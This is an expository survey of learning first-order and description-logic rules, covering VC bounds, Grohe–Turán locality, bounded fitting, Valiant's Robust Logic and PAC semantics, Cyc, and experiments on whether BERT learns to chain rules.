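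With nine people, merging two positive examples gives 81 nodes, and merging ten would give 9¹⁰, the same growth that can make the most specific conjunctive query so large. But the merged graph, like the original, has at most one outgoing link per node, so each connected piece is a tree or a single cycle with trees attached. To test a new pair, the learner needs only a few numbers about such a piece, which it can compute from the original graph. For example, Bob and Kim's lines meet after two steps and Max and Leo's after one, so the merged lines meet after two, the larger number. The length of a merged cycle is the least common multiple of the original cycle lengths.

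### Why a formula sees only a neighbourhood

In *Learnability and Definability in Trees and Similar Structures* (2004), Grohe and Turán found many more structures in which a bounded number of examples is enough. They relied on the *locality* of first-order logic, which goes back to a theorem of Haim Gaifman. In a row of a thousand people, each linked to the next, a formula about x can describe x's neighbours and their neighbours, but it needs more quantifiers to reach further. It can also express that somebody far away has some property, but in so long a row, whether this is true doesn't depend on where x stands. So whether the formula holds for x depends only on what the row looks like near x.

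Grohe and Turán show that a radius of 2^q − 1 is enough for formulas with quantifiers nested q deep. With q = 2 the radius is 3, and such formulas can distinguish at most four kinds of people, however long the row is: those at the ends, their neighbours, the next two, and everyone else. Other networks have more kinds, but their number stays bounded if the number of links per object is capped. With at most three links each, no more than 1 + 3 + 6 + 12 = 22 objects lie within three steps of x, and a fixed vocabulary allows only finitely many arrangements of so few objects.

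A parameter lets a formula treat people of the same kind differently, but only near the parameter. Closing the row into a ring makes everyone the same kind. Among any four people who are all more than 14 steps apart, at most one is within seven steps of the parameter. A depth-2 formula with one parameter gives the other three the same answer, so it cannot accept exactly two of the four. Each person has only 28 others within 14 steps, so any 88 people include four who are far enough apart. These formulas therefore cannot produce every possible labelling of 88 people, and the VC dimension is at most 87 on a ring of any length. The argument fails for the clubs because any two people share a club, so everyone is close to everyone else.

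Grohe and Turán prove that this works in general. If every first-order formula has bounded VC dimension on the neighbourhoods of each fixed radius in a class of structures, then every first-order formula also has bounded VC dimension on the whole structures. The result covers networks with a bounded number of links per object. It also covers planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing links, even when an object has arbitrarily many links.

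They also study *monadic second-order logic*, which adds quantifiers over sets of objects and can express that x and y are connected by a chain of links of any length. These formulas have bounded VC dimension on structures of bounded *tree-width*, a measure of how closely a network resembles a tree. On square grids the VC dimension is unbounded. For any class of graphs that includes all subgraphs of its members, the VC dimension is bounded exactly when the tree-width is bounded.

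A bounded VC dimension can still be enormous. Grohe and Turán construct formulas over strings of symbols such that the formulas' length grows in proportion to n and their VC dimension is at least a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below. For n = 5, the tower is a number with 19,729 digits.

### Learning without reading the whole network

*Learning first-order definable concepts over structures of small degree* (Grohe and Ritzert, 2017) gives a learning algorithm based on locality. The vocabulary, the number of objects per example, the number of parameters and the nesting depth of the target are fixed. The structure has n objects with at most d links each, and the algorithm gets t examples. If some formula within these limits fits the examples, the algorithm returns a formula that fits, with the same number of parameters but possibly greater depth, up to a constant limit. It starts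 from the objects in the examples and looks up their neighbours. Its running time is polynomial in log n, d and t, so it never reads most of a large structure.

A number of examples proportional to log(n/δ)/ε is enough for a PAC guarantee. If d is fixed in advance, a number proportional to log(1/δ)/ε is enough, regardless of the network's size. The guarantee covers the formula's error only in this network, not in others, where the named parameters may not exist.

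The result surprised Grohe and Ritzert, because a learner that has to keep the target's formula cannot work this fast. Suppose the formula is "y has property P" and only one object has P. With that object as the parameter, the formula is true of every x, but the learner would have to search the whole network to find the object. A learner that may change the formula can return "x = x" instead. In general, a parameter far from all the examples cannot distinguish two examples that otherwise look alike, so the learner can drop it and adjust the formula.

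The algorithm tries every parameter near the examples with every local formula up to the larger depth. For 100 single-object examples, one parameter and at most three links per object, a radius of 3 gives at most 145,800 candidate parameters. A radius of 7 gives up to 957 million, and the algorithm must try each with a huge number of formulas. Grohe and Ritzert call such algorithms "practically useless due to enormous hidden constants".

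One advantage of exhaustive search is that if no formula fits perfectly, the learner can keep the one with the fewest errors. This makes it an agnostic learner that needs on the order of log(n/δ)/ε² examples. Agnostic learning is intractable even for simple "or"s when the number of attributes can grow, but here the vocabulary and formula size are fixed, so the learner can try every formula.

If objects can have many links, a learner in general has to read the network. *Learning Definable Hypotheses on Trees* (Grienenberger and Ritzert, 2019) showed that on trees the learner has to read it only once. It builds an index in time proportional to the size of the tree, and can then learn monadic second-order formulas in logarithmic time.

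### Dense and sparse networks

A learner that may read the whole structure can try every candidate rule. For a fixed depth and number of parameters, this takes polynomial time on any structure, but the exponent grows with both. In *On the Parameterized Complexity of Learning First-Order Logic*, van Bergerem, Grohe and Ritzert (2021) asked whether the exponent can stay the same, with the depth and the number of parameters affecting only a constant factor. Problems with such algorithms are called *fixed-parameter tractable*.

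On arbitrary structures the answer is almost certainly no. Learning is AW[\*]-hard, even if a perfect formula exists and even if the learner may return a deeper formula with more parameters. Hardly anyone expects fast algorithms for AW[\*]-hard problems. One reason was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 refuted that hypothesis, but the refutation gives no fast algorithm for AW[\*].

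The proof uses a learner to check whether a statement "there is an x such that ψ(x)" holds in a given graph. For each pair of objects u and v, the checker gives the learner two examples, u negative and v positive. If any formula of the relevant depth separates u from v, the learner must return a formula that separates them. A graph of 100 objects takes 4,950 calls to the learner. The checker uses the answers to discard objects until only a bounded number remain, with at least one of every kind. It then tests ψ on these, using the same method for the quantifiers inside ψ. A fast learner would therefore give a fast checker, and checking first-order statements is hard for AW[\*]. The difficulty comes from evaluating deep formulas, so no choice of learning method can avoid it.

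On sparse structures, van Bergerem and colleagues do find a fixed-parameter tractable learner, and it works agnostically. The graphs must come from an (effectively) *nowhere dense* class, which can be defined by a game. In each round, Connector picks an object, play continues among the objects within r steps of it, and Splitter removes one of these. Splitter wins when nothing is left. The class is nowhere dense if, for every r, there is a fixed number of rounds within which Splitter can win on every graph in the class. In a star, with one centre linked to a million other objects, Splitter removes the centre and wins in the next round. In a graph where a million objects are all linked to one another, the game lasts a million rounds.

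Unlike the 2017 result, the theorem covers the star, whose centre has a million links. But the running time is polynomial in the size of the whole structure, and the output may have more parameters than the target, by a factor equal to the number of rounds. The extra parameters are essentially the objects that Splitter removes. The number of examples does not depend on the size of the graph, because first-order formulas have bounded VC dimension on nowhere dense classes.

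### Searching for the smallest rule

A learner can also guarantee how many examples it needs without guaranteeing how long it takes, as Popper does for logic programs. *Bounded fitting* does this by using a satisfiability solver to look for a rule of size 1 that fits the examples, then one of size 2, and so on. If there are 30 symbols and the target has size 10, there are about 30¹⁰ candidates up to that size, and about 370 examples are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

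*SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC* applies this to ALC, a language for describing categories. An ALC expression states conditions on one object, such as "at least one child is female" or "every child is male", and can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". ALC cannot express the revenge rule, because that rule concerns a pair of people.

Finding the smallest fitting expression is NP-complete even with one positive and one negative example, two relations and one property. The proof encodes the covering problem from Valiant's 1985 paper, in which one seeks the smallest set that has a member in common with every set on a list. Finding *some* ALC expression that fits is easy, but it may be a poor one. The paper proves that the following algorithms need more than polynomially many examples, in almost every version of the language that has a quantifier and at least one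 of "and" and "or":

- those that always return a most specific fitting expression, if one exists (except with only "there is" and "or");
- those that always return a most general one, if one exists (except with only "for all" and "and");
- those that always return one with the least nesting of quantifiers (no exceptions).

In the proof of the third result, each example is an object at the start of a chain of n links, each of type r or s. The positive examples also start a second chain, of n + 1 links of type t. The target rule is that the object has this second chain, which takes n + 1 nested quantifiers to express. A learner that minimises nesting instead lists the r-s chains in the positive examples, which takes only n. With n = 20 there are about a million such chains, so a sample of 100 will almost never contain the same chain with both labels, and the list fits the sample. But no expression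 of depth n can reach the end of the second chain, so this learner does no better than chance on new examples. Bounded fitting does find the target rule, which is short.

For each size, the program gives the solver a formula that describes an unknown expression and its truth value on every object. For the Carcinogenesis data set, which has 19,221 objects and 133 properties, one part of the formula for expressions of size 4 needs more than ten million clauses. Only 105 combinations of properties occur in the data, and an encoding that uses this fact needs 209,628 clauses for the same part. The program found an exact fit on all 45 problems about family relations. The learner SParCEL was often faster but missed five. With a limit of five minutes, the solver was about as accurate as EvoLearner, an evolutionary method, on five of six standard data sets and much more accurate on the sixth (77%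 against 46%).

*Bounded Fitting for Expressive Description Logics*, from May 2026, adds counting, numeric thresholds and links followed backwards. One of its expressions describes male elephants that have at least two daughters or weigh at least three tons. The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an expression fitting as many of the examples as possible. This algorithm can't have a PAC guarantee, because a fast learner with one for this language could be used to break ciphers, and it overfit in tests. On the Hepatitis data, its expressions had an average size of 53,270 and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.53 on new cases, while bounded fitting used expressions of size 5 and scored 0.81.

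With the new kinds of condition, infinitely many expressions can have the same size, so the guarantee needs a new proof. For counting, it holds if the largest number the program allows grows with the size k, at least in proportion to k and at most as fast as 2 to the power of a polynomial in k. For thresholds, the guarantee fails if all numbers are available from the start, because "has an account with exactly j euros" is equally short for every j. If people can have any number of accounts, the amounts play the same role as the clubs in Maass and Turán's example. The guarantee holds again if the number of links per object is bounded, or if each numeric feature has a bounded number of possible values.

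Before searching, the program merges objects that no expression in the language can tell apart, but it keeps copies where an expression might count them. The times below are for searching all sizes up to 8 on a laptop.

| Language | Hepatitis: objects left of 6,812 | Hepatitis: seconds | Mammographic: objects left of 975 | Mammographic: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALC | 9 | 1.6 | 94 | 5.8 |
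| with thresholds | 3,720 | 502 | 364 | 9.2 |
| with thresholds and counting | 5,253 | 2,817 | 364 | 10.5 |
| with thresholds, counting and backward links | 6,812 | 9,124 | 975 | 40.7 |

Without merging, the ALC search on Hepatitis took 37 seconds. In the full language, merging removed no objects from either data set, and the search on Hepatitis took two and a half hours.

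## 2000–2006: Robust Logic, a system for learning rules and chaining them

Most of the learners described so far stop once they have found a rule, or a small program, for one relation. A system that reasons about everyday life would need thousands of rules and a way to chain them. Valiant asks in his 2026 paper whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine. People can answer without having seen any examples about Greek philosophers and kitchen appliances, presumably because they combine rules that they learned separately.

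Robust Logic is Valiant's system for learning such rules and chaining them. He presented it at a conference in 1999 and published it in full in *Robust logics* (2000). He wanted to avoid the inconsistencies that can arise when people write rules by hand. Mathematicians use their terms consistently, but in a large program about everyday matters, one programmer may count any rude remark as an insult and another only a public one. Rules that are sensible separately can then produce nonsense together. If the system learns all its rules from the same world, using the same programs to recognise insults, the rules agree approximately with the world and therefore with one another, and no programmer has to oversee them all.

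### Scenes with unknown facts

A scene in Robust Logic has n objects and assigns one of three values, true, false or unknown, to every relation for every choice of objects. *AI Reasoning Systems* (Cheng, 2018), a review that restates Valiant's main proofs, writes a scene as a list with n^r entries for each relation of arity r. For the story of Bob, Joe and Sue, the list has 36 entries, including those for the names. If a text mentions only that Bob insulted Joe and that Sue likes Joe, the nine entries for Revenges are unknown, and the system should fill them in. A system that treated missing facts as false, as many logic programs do, would rule out revenge from the start. Later papers, such as *Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning* (2019), call a scene with unknown entries *obscured*.

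The objects are only placeholders. *A Neuroidal Architecture for Cognitive Computation* (Valiant, 1998) describes an earlier design in which a small working memory with about ten places holds a scene. "Shakespeare" is a relation of arity 1 that may hold of whatever is currently in, say, the third place, and no place permanently stands for him. Similarly, "the mother of x" becomes a relation between two places.

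The small memory limits the number of entries. With ten objects, a relation of arity 2 has 100 entries. With 1,000 objects, it has a million, and a relation of arity 3 has a billion. A text of 1,000 words states far fewer facts, but the running time is guaranteed only to be polynomial in the length of the full list of entries. Valiant concludes that this encoding is impractical for the long texts that language models process, so his 2026 proposal uses only relations of arity 1.

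### From schemas to a table

The columns of the learner's table are conditions, as in Valiant's 1985 method, and Robust Logic gets them from a fixed set of schemas. Valiant's 2026 paper lists these six as an example. Different letters stand for different objects.

| Schema | In words | An instance |
|---|---|---|
| (i) B(x) | x has a property | x is proud |
| (ii) there is a y such that B(x, y) | x is related to something | x insulted someone |
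| (iii) there is a y such that B(x, y) and C(y) | x is related to something that has a property | x insulted someone powerful |
| (iv) there is a y such that B(x, y) and C(x, y) | x is related to one thing in two ways | x insulted someone whom x likes |
| (v) there are y and z such that B(x, y) and C(x, z) | x is related to two different things | x insulted someone and likes someone else |
| (vi) there is an x such that B(x, y) and C(x, z) | something is related to both y and z | someone was insulted by y and is liked by z |

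The last schema is the revenge condition with both relations reversed, so that "insulted" becomes "was insulted by". Only this one of the six can connect the avenger with the target of the revenge, because the others have only one free variable.

The earlier design had no such compound conditions. A variable that occurred twice among the conditions of a rule also had to occur in its conclusion. To define a grandfather as the father of someone's mother, the system therefore needed a "grandfather" relation with three arguments, with the mother as the third. With ten objects, the third argument raises the number of entries from 100 to 1,000. Valiant noted at the time that a separate unit for the compound condition would avoid the extra argument, and a filled schema also avoids it.

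With a vocabulary of 100 properties and 100 relations of arity 2, each relation readable in both directions, schemas (i) to (v) have 60,300 different instances, and each instance can describe either the avenger or the other person. Schema (vi) adds 200 × 200 = 40,000. The table for Revenges(z, x) therefore has 160,600 columns, however many objects a scene contains. Its rows are pairs of objects from the training scenes, labelled by whether the first took revenge on the second.

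The system passes this table to a standard learner such as Winnow, which learns weighted votes, known as *linear threshold* rules. If the target is an "or" of three instances, Winnow makes at most 109 mistakes on this table. Cheng restates Valiant's theorem that if a class of functions is PAC learnable, then relational rules that combine their conditions with a function from that class are PAC learnable from the same number of examples. As in 1985, the proof carries over from the case without objects, and Cheng says that it "borders on tautological". The main restriction comes from the schemas, because a condition that fits none of them has no column in the table.

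### Why the rule is an approximate equivalence

People would probably state the revenge rule as an implication: if x insulted someone whom z likes, then z takes revenge on x. An implication is false only where its condition holds and its conclusion doesn't, so a learner could avoid all errors by choosing a condition that never holds. In PAC learning, every act of revenge that the condition doesn't cover is also an error. Valiant therefore reads a learned rule as an approximate equivalence and writes it with ≈ instead of an arrow.

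Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs have a revenge between them, that 30 of these revenges were for insults to a friend, and that people always avenge such insults. The implication then has no exceptions. As an equivalence, the same rule misses the other 70 revenges, an error of 7%, which is not much better than the 10% error of the rule "nobody takes revenge". If the learner finds two more conditions that cover 40 and 25 of the remaining revenges without false alarms, the error falls to 0.5%.

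So the left-hand side has to cover nearly all the common reasons for revenge. Valiant joins several filled schemas with "or" and replaces "insulted" with the broader relation "did something bad to", which the system must already be able to recognise. If a tenth of all revenges have causes that no schema can express, the error in this example cannot fall below 1%, however many examples there are, unless the rule gets some of those cases right by chance.

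In return, an equivalence also lets the system draw negative conclusions. When all the listed reasons are known to be absent, the system can conclude that there was no revenge and use that fact in other rules. The implication doesn't determine whether there was revenge in that case.

### Filling in a scene

To reason about an obscured scene, the system tries each rule on every choice of objects. If the known facts determine whether the left-hand side holds, it records the result in the scene. It repeats these steps until nothing changes. In Cheng's version, an entry stays undecided if two rules give it opposite values.

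A linear threshold rule can give a definite answer even when some of its conditions are unknown. Suppose the learned rule gives weight 1 to "x insulted someone whom z likes", weight 1 to "x stole from z" and weight −1 to "x apologised to z", and predicts revenge if the sum is at least 1. If the insult and the theft are known to have happened and the apology is unknown, the sum is 1 or 2, so the system concludes that there was revenge. If the insult happened, the theft did not, and the apology is unknown, the sum is 0 or 1, so the system can't apply the rule until another rule determines whether x apologised.

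With 20 objects, each rule about pairs has 400 choices. The running time is polynomial in the number of objects as long as the arity is bounded.

### PAC semantics and the 80% conclusion

Learned rules have exceptions, so a system that chains them needs a definition of truth that allows for exceptions. Valiant called his definition *PAC semantics*. In Juba's version (*Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, 2012), a formula is *(1 − ε)-valid* if it is true with probability at least 1 − ε in a scene drawn from the distribution that produced the examples. Within each scene, a formula is true or false in the ordinary way.

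Suppose the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" are each true in at least 90% of scenes. Each fails in at most 10% of scenes, so both are true in at least 80%. Whenever both are true, "if A, then C" is also true, so it holds in at least 80% of scenes.

This argument is known as the *union bound*. It does not depend on the form of the rules or require them to fail independently. Juba states it for any derivation that is valid in classical logic. If the premises are (1 − ε₁)-valid, (1 − ε₂)-valid and so on, the conclusion fails with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂ + …. Juba also proves that no better bound for all the premises together is possible without further knowledge of the distribution. For example, if 10 scenes in 100 break only the first rule and another 10 break only the second, both rules hold in exactly 80.

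Ten rules that are each 99% valid support a conclusion that is at least 90% valid, but for a hundred such rules the bound is zero. The bound depends on the number of different rules, not the number of steps. If a proof applies the revenge rule to fifty pairs of people, the rule still counts once, because it is true in a scene only if it has no exception there.

That is a strict requirement. *Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning* (Ge and Juba, 2026) gives the example "every squirrel is grey", which is 90% valid if at least 90% of scenes contain no squirrel of another colour. If each squirrel independently has a 99% chance of being grey, the statement holds in about 90% of scenes with ten squirrels but only 37% of scenes with a hundred.

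A learner that measures its error on random pairs of objects must therefore make that error very small. Cheng's version of the soundness proof divides the permitted error ε by the number of rules and by n^α, the number of ways to choose objects for a rule of arity α from a scene of n objects. Ten rules about pairs can be applied in 4,000 ways in a scene of 20 people, so for ε = 0.1 each rule may be wrong about at most one pair in 40,000. If each rule comes from a class of 10¹² candidates, the bound from the first section requires about 1.38 million independent pairs for 99% confidence in all ten rules.

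The learner can also treat a whole scene as one example and count a candidate as wrong if it mislabels any pair in the scene. It then needs 3,454 scenes with every pair labelled. These contain the same number of pairs, 1.38 million, but only the scenes have to be independent.

The 80% refers to all scenes, including those where A is false and "if A, then C" is trivially true. If A holds in only a quarter of scenes, exceptions in 20% of all scenes could make C wrong in four out of five scenes where A holds. To guarantee that C is right in 90% of the scenes where A holds in this example, each of the two rules would have to be 98.75% valid.

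Chaining accurate rules can produce an inaccurate one if the accuracy of "if A, then B" is defined as the share of cases with A in which B also holds. Valiant's 1998 paper describes the relationship between two conditions in roughly this way. All penguins are birds and, say, 99% of birds fly, but no penguin does. In PAC semantics, "if it is a penguin, it flies" can be 99% valid, because few scenes contain a penguin. The system needs a better rule about flying, such as a threshold rule in which "bird" has weight 1 and "penguin" has weight −1, and it will learn one only if penguins are common enough in its training scenes to affect the error.

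### When earlier conclusions have changed the scene

Valiant states that chaining is sound if the rules still hold for the distribution of scenes as the system updates the scenes. Whether this is a serious restriction depends on what the rules describe.

If every obscured scene has a complete scene behind it, and the rules are 90% valid for the complete scenes, then the proof above holds without a further assumption, because adding a correct conclusion to an obscured scene doesn't change the complete one. But a system that learns from texts does not see complete scenes. Its rules describe what is stated in the texts, while its conclusions are facts missing from them.

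For example, the second rule might be that x is afraid of z if z took revenge on x. Stories tend to report spectacular revenge, and fear may follow in 90% of those cases. The first rule, which infers revenge, then adds the cases that the stories leave out, most of them petty. If fear follows in only 30% of these, the second rule is wrong in most of the scenes where the first rule added revenge, although it did well in training. The first rule also makes mistakes, which can produce combinations of facts that never occur in a real scene.

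In 1998, Valiant described a remedy: train the parts of the system in sequence. The second learner then trains on scenes that already include the first rule's conclusions, with their errors. It learns to predict fear from the kind of input it will get in use, so errors in the first rule need not spread. For instance, if the first rule wrongly infers revenge between brothers, the second can learn to discount that conclusion for brothers. This method requires an order among the rules, which does not exist when two relations each help to predict the other. Improving the first rule later would also require retraining the second.

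Another difficulty is that training scenes have gaps. Stories often report revenge but seldom report that an insult had no consequences, so the exceptions to the revenge rule are mostly invisible. Ge and Juba prove that if the gaps always hide the exceptions, no algorithm can distinguish a rule that is always true from one that is often false, because both can produce the same data. Learning becomes possible if, whenever a rule is false in a scene, the visible part of the scene reveals an exception with probability at least η. To check one given rule with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 30 complete scenes without an exception are enough. If the scenes have gaps and η is 0.2, it takes 150.

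### Almost everyone, or almost every scene

Terwijn (2005), in *Probabilistic Logic and Induction*, proposed a different way to combine PAC learning with first-order logic. He starts from a single world, finite or infinite, and a probability distribution over its objects. "For all x" then means "for objects with total probability at least 1 − ε", while "there is an x" keeps its usual meaning.

If three people in a town of 100 have taken revenge, ε = 0.05, and everyone has equal weight, then "nobody took revenge" is true because it holds for 97% of the people. "Somebody took revenge" is also true. Terwijn accepts that a sentence and its negation can both be true because the definition fits what can be learned from a sample. One avenger in a sample proves that somebody took revenge, but no sample can prove with certainty that nobody did.

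With this definition, he can decide whether any given sentence holds, using random objects and the facts that hold among them. For n quantifiers, his algorithm uses ((1/ε) ln(n/δ))ⁿ objects. The revenge rule, written as an implication about three people, takes about 68,600 objects for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The algorithm answers that either the sentence or its negation holds, and when both do, either answer is correct. It tests a sentence it is given, but Robust Logic has to find the sentence itself.

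Chaining is not valid in Terwijn's logic, where "if P, then Q" means "not P, or Q". In the town, "somebody took revenge" is true, so "if nobody took revenge, the town is at peace" is true whether or not the town is at peace. "Nobody took revenge" is also true, but it doesn't follow that the town is at peace. Chaining is safe in PAC semantics because each scene obeys classical logic, and only the number of scenes in which a rule holds is approximate.

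Some limits are the same under both definitions. The three statements "everything is red", "everything is square" and "a thing is red exactly when it is not square" contradict one another. Terwijn shows that all three can be approximately true together if and only if ε is at least 1/3. The threshold is also 1/3 in PAC semantics, because at least one statement fails in every scene with objects, so their probabilities of failing add up to at least 1 and cannot all be below 1/3.

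### Many rules from one set of scenes

Valiant (2006) argued in *Knowledge Infusion* that a system can learn many concepts from the same data, so rules don't each need their own examples. If they did, a system with a thousand rules would be impractical. "Knowledge infusion" is his name for giving a machine commonsense knowledge in a form it can reason with.

The argument is again a union bound. Suppose a learner fails with probability at most δ/N on one rule. If it uses the same sample to learn N rules, the probability that it fails on any of them is at most δ, even though the failures are not independent. For a learner that always finds a fitting rule in a class H, the number of examples is therefore

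m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln N + ln(1/δ)),

which grows only with the logarithm of N. The middle column of this table uses 10¹² candidates per rule, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and each example is a completely labelled scene.

| Rules to learn | Scenes, if each rule must hold in 90% of scenes | Scenes, if all rules must hold together in 90% of scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 307 | 307 |
| 1,000 | 376 | about 375,000 |
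| 1,000,000 | 445 | about 444 million |

The last column divides ε by the number of rules, as the soundness proof does for a conclusion that depends on all of them. Most conclusions depend on only a few. If no chain uses more than ten of the thousand rules, 3,754 scenes are enough for every conclusion to be 90% valid. The number of examples needed therefore grows with the length of the chains and hardly at all with the number of rules. *Knowledge Infusion* (Valiant, 2008) describes the errors of such a system as bounded by the inverse of the effort spent on learning. In the formula, doubling the number of scenes halves ε. But computing time does grow in proportion to the number of rules.

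Cheng also reports that the 2006 theorem implies weaker guarantees for rarer relations. If a rule has error at most ε and predicts "yes" for a share φ of the cases, at least 1 − ε/φ of its "yes" answers are right, and it finds at least 1 − ε/(φ − ε) of the true cases. With ε = 0.01, these minimums are 90% and 89% when φ = 0.1, but 50% and zero when φ = 0.02. The system can measure φ on its own data and use it to choose which rules to rely on.

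Valiant pointed out in 1998 that if a system has hundreds of thousands of units, each right 99% of the time, many will be wrong about almost any scene. With 200,000 units, an average of 2,000 will be wrong about each scene, and some will contradict correct answers, as when the units for "horse" and "dog" both respond to the same animal. He proposed pairing each unit with a second one that learns from past cases which other units should overrule the first. If units 2, 5 and 8 take precedence over unit 7, the second unit for 7 responds only if x₇ − x₂ − x₅ − x₈ is at least 1, where each x is 1 if that unit responds and 0 otherwise. This condition is also a linear threshold, so the same learners can find it from few examples.

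All of this requires scenes in which someone has recorded the values of the relations to be learned. *Knowledge Infusion* (2006) describes preparing such teaching materials as a new challenge. In 1998 Valiant had considered dictionaries and annotated text, and doubted whether unannotated text would state all the necessary commonsense knowledge explicitly. In 2008 he and Loizos Michael tried the method on newspaper articles.

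## 2008–2026: tests of whether rules are learned in practice

Valiant wanted machines to learn common sense from data. The best-known attempt to write it down by hand is Cyc, a project of the company Cycorp. In *Searching for Common Sense*, Cyc builders Matuszek, Witbrock and colleagues argue for writing first and learning later, because a program can learn effectively only if it already has a core of common sense that gives new information a context. For example, to reject the claim that the sculptor Auguste Rodin founded a group that began 72 years after his death, a program must already have the dates and the rule that dead people don't found anything.

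After about twenty years, specialists had written 3.2 million facts and rules into Cyc in a formal language, covering 280,000 concepts and more than 12,000 relations. Each entry belongs to a "microtheory", a context for reasoning, so a rule that holds in one context need not hold in another. This partly answers Valiant's objection that rules written by different programmers conflict, although someone still has to decide which context applies.

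Cycorp then tested whether the core could help Cyc learn more. The program chose 348 questions, such as who founded a given organisation, turned them into Google searches and extracted 1,016 candidate facts. Cyc already contained 384 of these. The check against the core rejected four others as contradictory, and a second search for each claim as a sentence on the web rejected 566. A person then reviewed the remaining 61 and found 32 correct. In a sample of 53 that the second search had rejected, eight were correct.

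This result only weakly supports the claim that learning needs a hand-written core. The consistency check, which is how common sense is used in the Rodin example, removed only four of 632 new candidates. The core also helped by supplying the questions and specifying what kind of thing could count as an answer. But the numbers don't show how a program without the core would have done, and the program learned only facts about particular things, not rules with variables.

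### Half a million news sentences

In 2008 Michael and Valiant had a system learn common-sense rules from text. They used half a million news sentences and 268 target words. They deleted a target word from a sentence, and the system had to predict it. Because the original sentence supplies the right answer, this method doesn't need specially prepared teaching materials.

A parser turned each sentence into a scene with relations of arity at most 2, a limit that keeps scenes small. For example, "the senator insulted the mayor, whose brother demanded an apology" could become a scene with three people, in which Insulted and Brother each link two of them.

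Michael and Valiant first measured how well the system could predict the deleted words from the words within a fixed distance of the gap and their parts of speech. This baseline was demanding because the same approach had already worked very well on other language tasks. They then had the system learn additional rules from the corpus, meant to capture common sense, and chained them, which measurably improved on the baseline. They described this as apparently the first demonstration that a system can learn common-sense rules from natural text, on a massive scale, reliably enough for chaining to help.

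The theory explains part of this. Under the union bound from the previous section, learning 268 rules from the same sentences takes only ln 268/ε more examples than learning one, or 56 more for ε = 0.1. But that bound assumes some allowed rule is always right, and no rule can always restore a missing word. After "the brother demanded an", for example, the next word could be "apology", "inquiry" or "explanation". The evidence for the learned rules is therefore their measured accuracy, not the theorem.

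The same is true of chaining. In PAC semantics, the errors of the rules in a chain may add up, so chaining four rules that are each wrong 30% of the time guarantees nothing about the conclusion. Rules for guessing words are often wrong, but chaining them still helped, so in this corpus, at least, the errors did less damage than the worst case allows.

In this experiment, the added rules can use parts of the sentence that the baseline doesn't see, so comparing them only with the baseline can't separate the benefit of chaining from the benefit of reading more of the sentence. The rules also describe what newspapers print, which differs from what usually happens. The test used news sentences, so it doesn't show how the rules would do on letters or court records.

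### A network that passes one test and fails the next

Language models also learn by predicting words, but from far more text, and they contain no readable list of rules. Researchers therefore have to judge from a model's answers whether it has learned a rule. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT this way, a Google model trained to fill in deleted words.

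Their problems use simple rules without objects. Each problem lists some facts ("Alice is proud"), some rules ("if proud, rude" and "if rude and rich, feared") and a question ("is Alice feared?"). The answer is no, because nothing shows that Alice is rich. The adjectives come from a list of 150, and their meanings don't matter. A problem has at most 30 adjectives and 120 rules, and its *depth*, the number of chaining steps it requires, is at most 6. Each problem supplies its own rules, so the network has to learn the general procedure of chaining them, from problems labelled "yes" or "no".

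Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT is large enough to solve chaining problems. They set its weights by hand so that the first layer reads the problem and each later layer performs one step of chaining. This version solved every problem up to depth 10.

They then trained BERT in the usual way on several hundred thousand problems generated by two methods. The *rules-first* method picks facts and rules at random and works out the answer. The *answers-first* method decides at random which adjectives are true and then picks facts and rules consistent with that choice. Both methods can produce every possible problem, but with different probabilities. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

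| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Answers first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

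A network that had learned to chain rules would do equally well on both kinds of problem. Training on a mixture didn't fix this either, since a small change to the answers-first method cut accuracy at depth 6 to 55%.

Zhang and colleagues found that BERT relied on clues that correlate with the answer, such as the number of rules. Adding a rule can never undo a proof, so the answer is "yes" more often in problems with more rules. In the rules-first data, the answer is "yes" for half of the problems with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80 rules. When the researchers balanced the training data so that the number of rules barely helped predict the answer, accuracy on answers-first problems of depth 6 rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

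Removing every such clue is impractical. If a share p of the problems with some feature have the answer "yes", balancing keeps only a share 2(1 − p) of them. Among problems with 15 facts, p is 0.908, so balancing requires generating about 5.5 times as many problems as it keeps. If the average number of conditions per rule is also between 2.65 and 2.75, p is 0.975 and the factor is 20. For problems that also have exactly 58 rules, the factor is about 56. There are many more features, and they can be combined in many ways.

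### Why the guarantee permits this

These results are compatible with PAC learning. The network trained on rules-first problems is wrong on 1.4% of new problems of the same kind, averaged over the seven depths, which is well within a guarantee with ε = 0.05. The guarantee applies only to examples drawn from the same distribution as the training examples, and a learner can meet it without finding the intended rule, as long as its own rule seldom disagrees with the intended one on that distribution.

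If a hypothesis has error at most ε on the training distribution, and no example becomes more than R times as likely when the distribution changes, its error on the new distribution is at most Rε. This bound is useful when R is small. But the network trained on answers-first data gets 0.1% of answers-first depth-2 problems wrong and 47% of rules-first ones, so the problems it gets wrong are 470 times as common among the rules-first problems. If the new distribution contains examples that never occur in training, R is infinite and any error is possible.

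A learner that outputs a readable rule can still have this problem. Suppose people take revenge on anyone who insults someone they like, and in 98% of the training scenes the people who like the victim are exactly the victim's relatives. The rule "z takes revenge on x if x insulted a relative of z" may be wrong in only 2% of scenes, so a learner with ε = 0.05 may output it. In an office where nobody is related, that rule never predicts revenge. If the two conditions sometimes differ in training, more examples help because they allow a smaller ε, which rules out the wrong rule. If the conditions never differ, no number of examples from that distribution can distinguish them.

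A learner that can ask about invented scenes avoids this difficulty. For example, it can make up a scene in which someone is insulted in front of a friend who isn't a relative, and ask a teacher whether revenge follows. The researchers who took up Zhang's problems in 2026 used a similar method.

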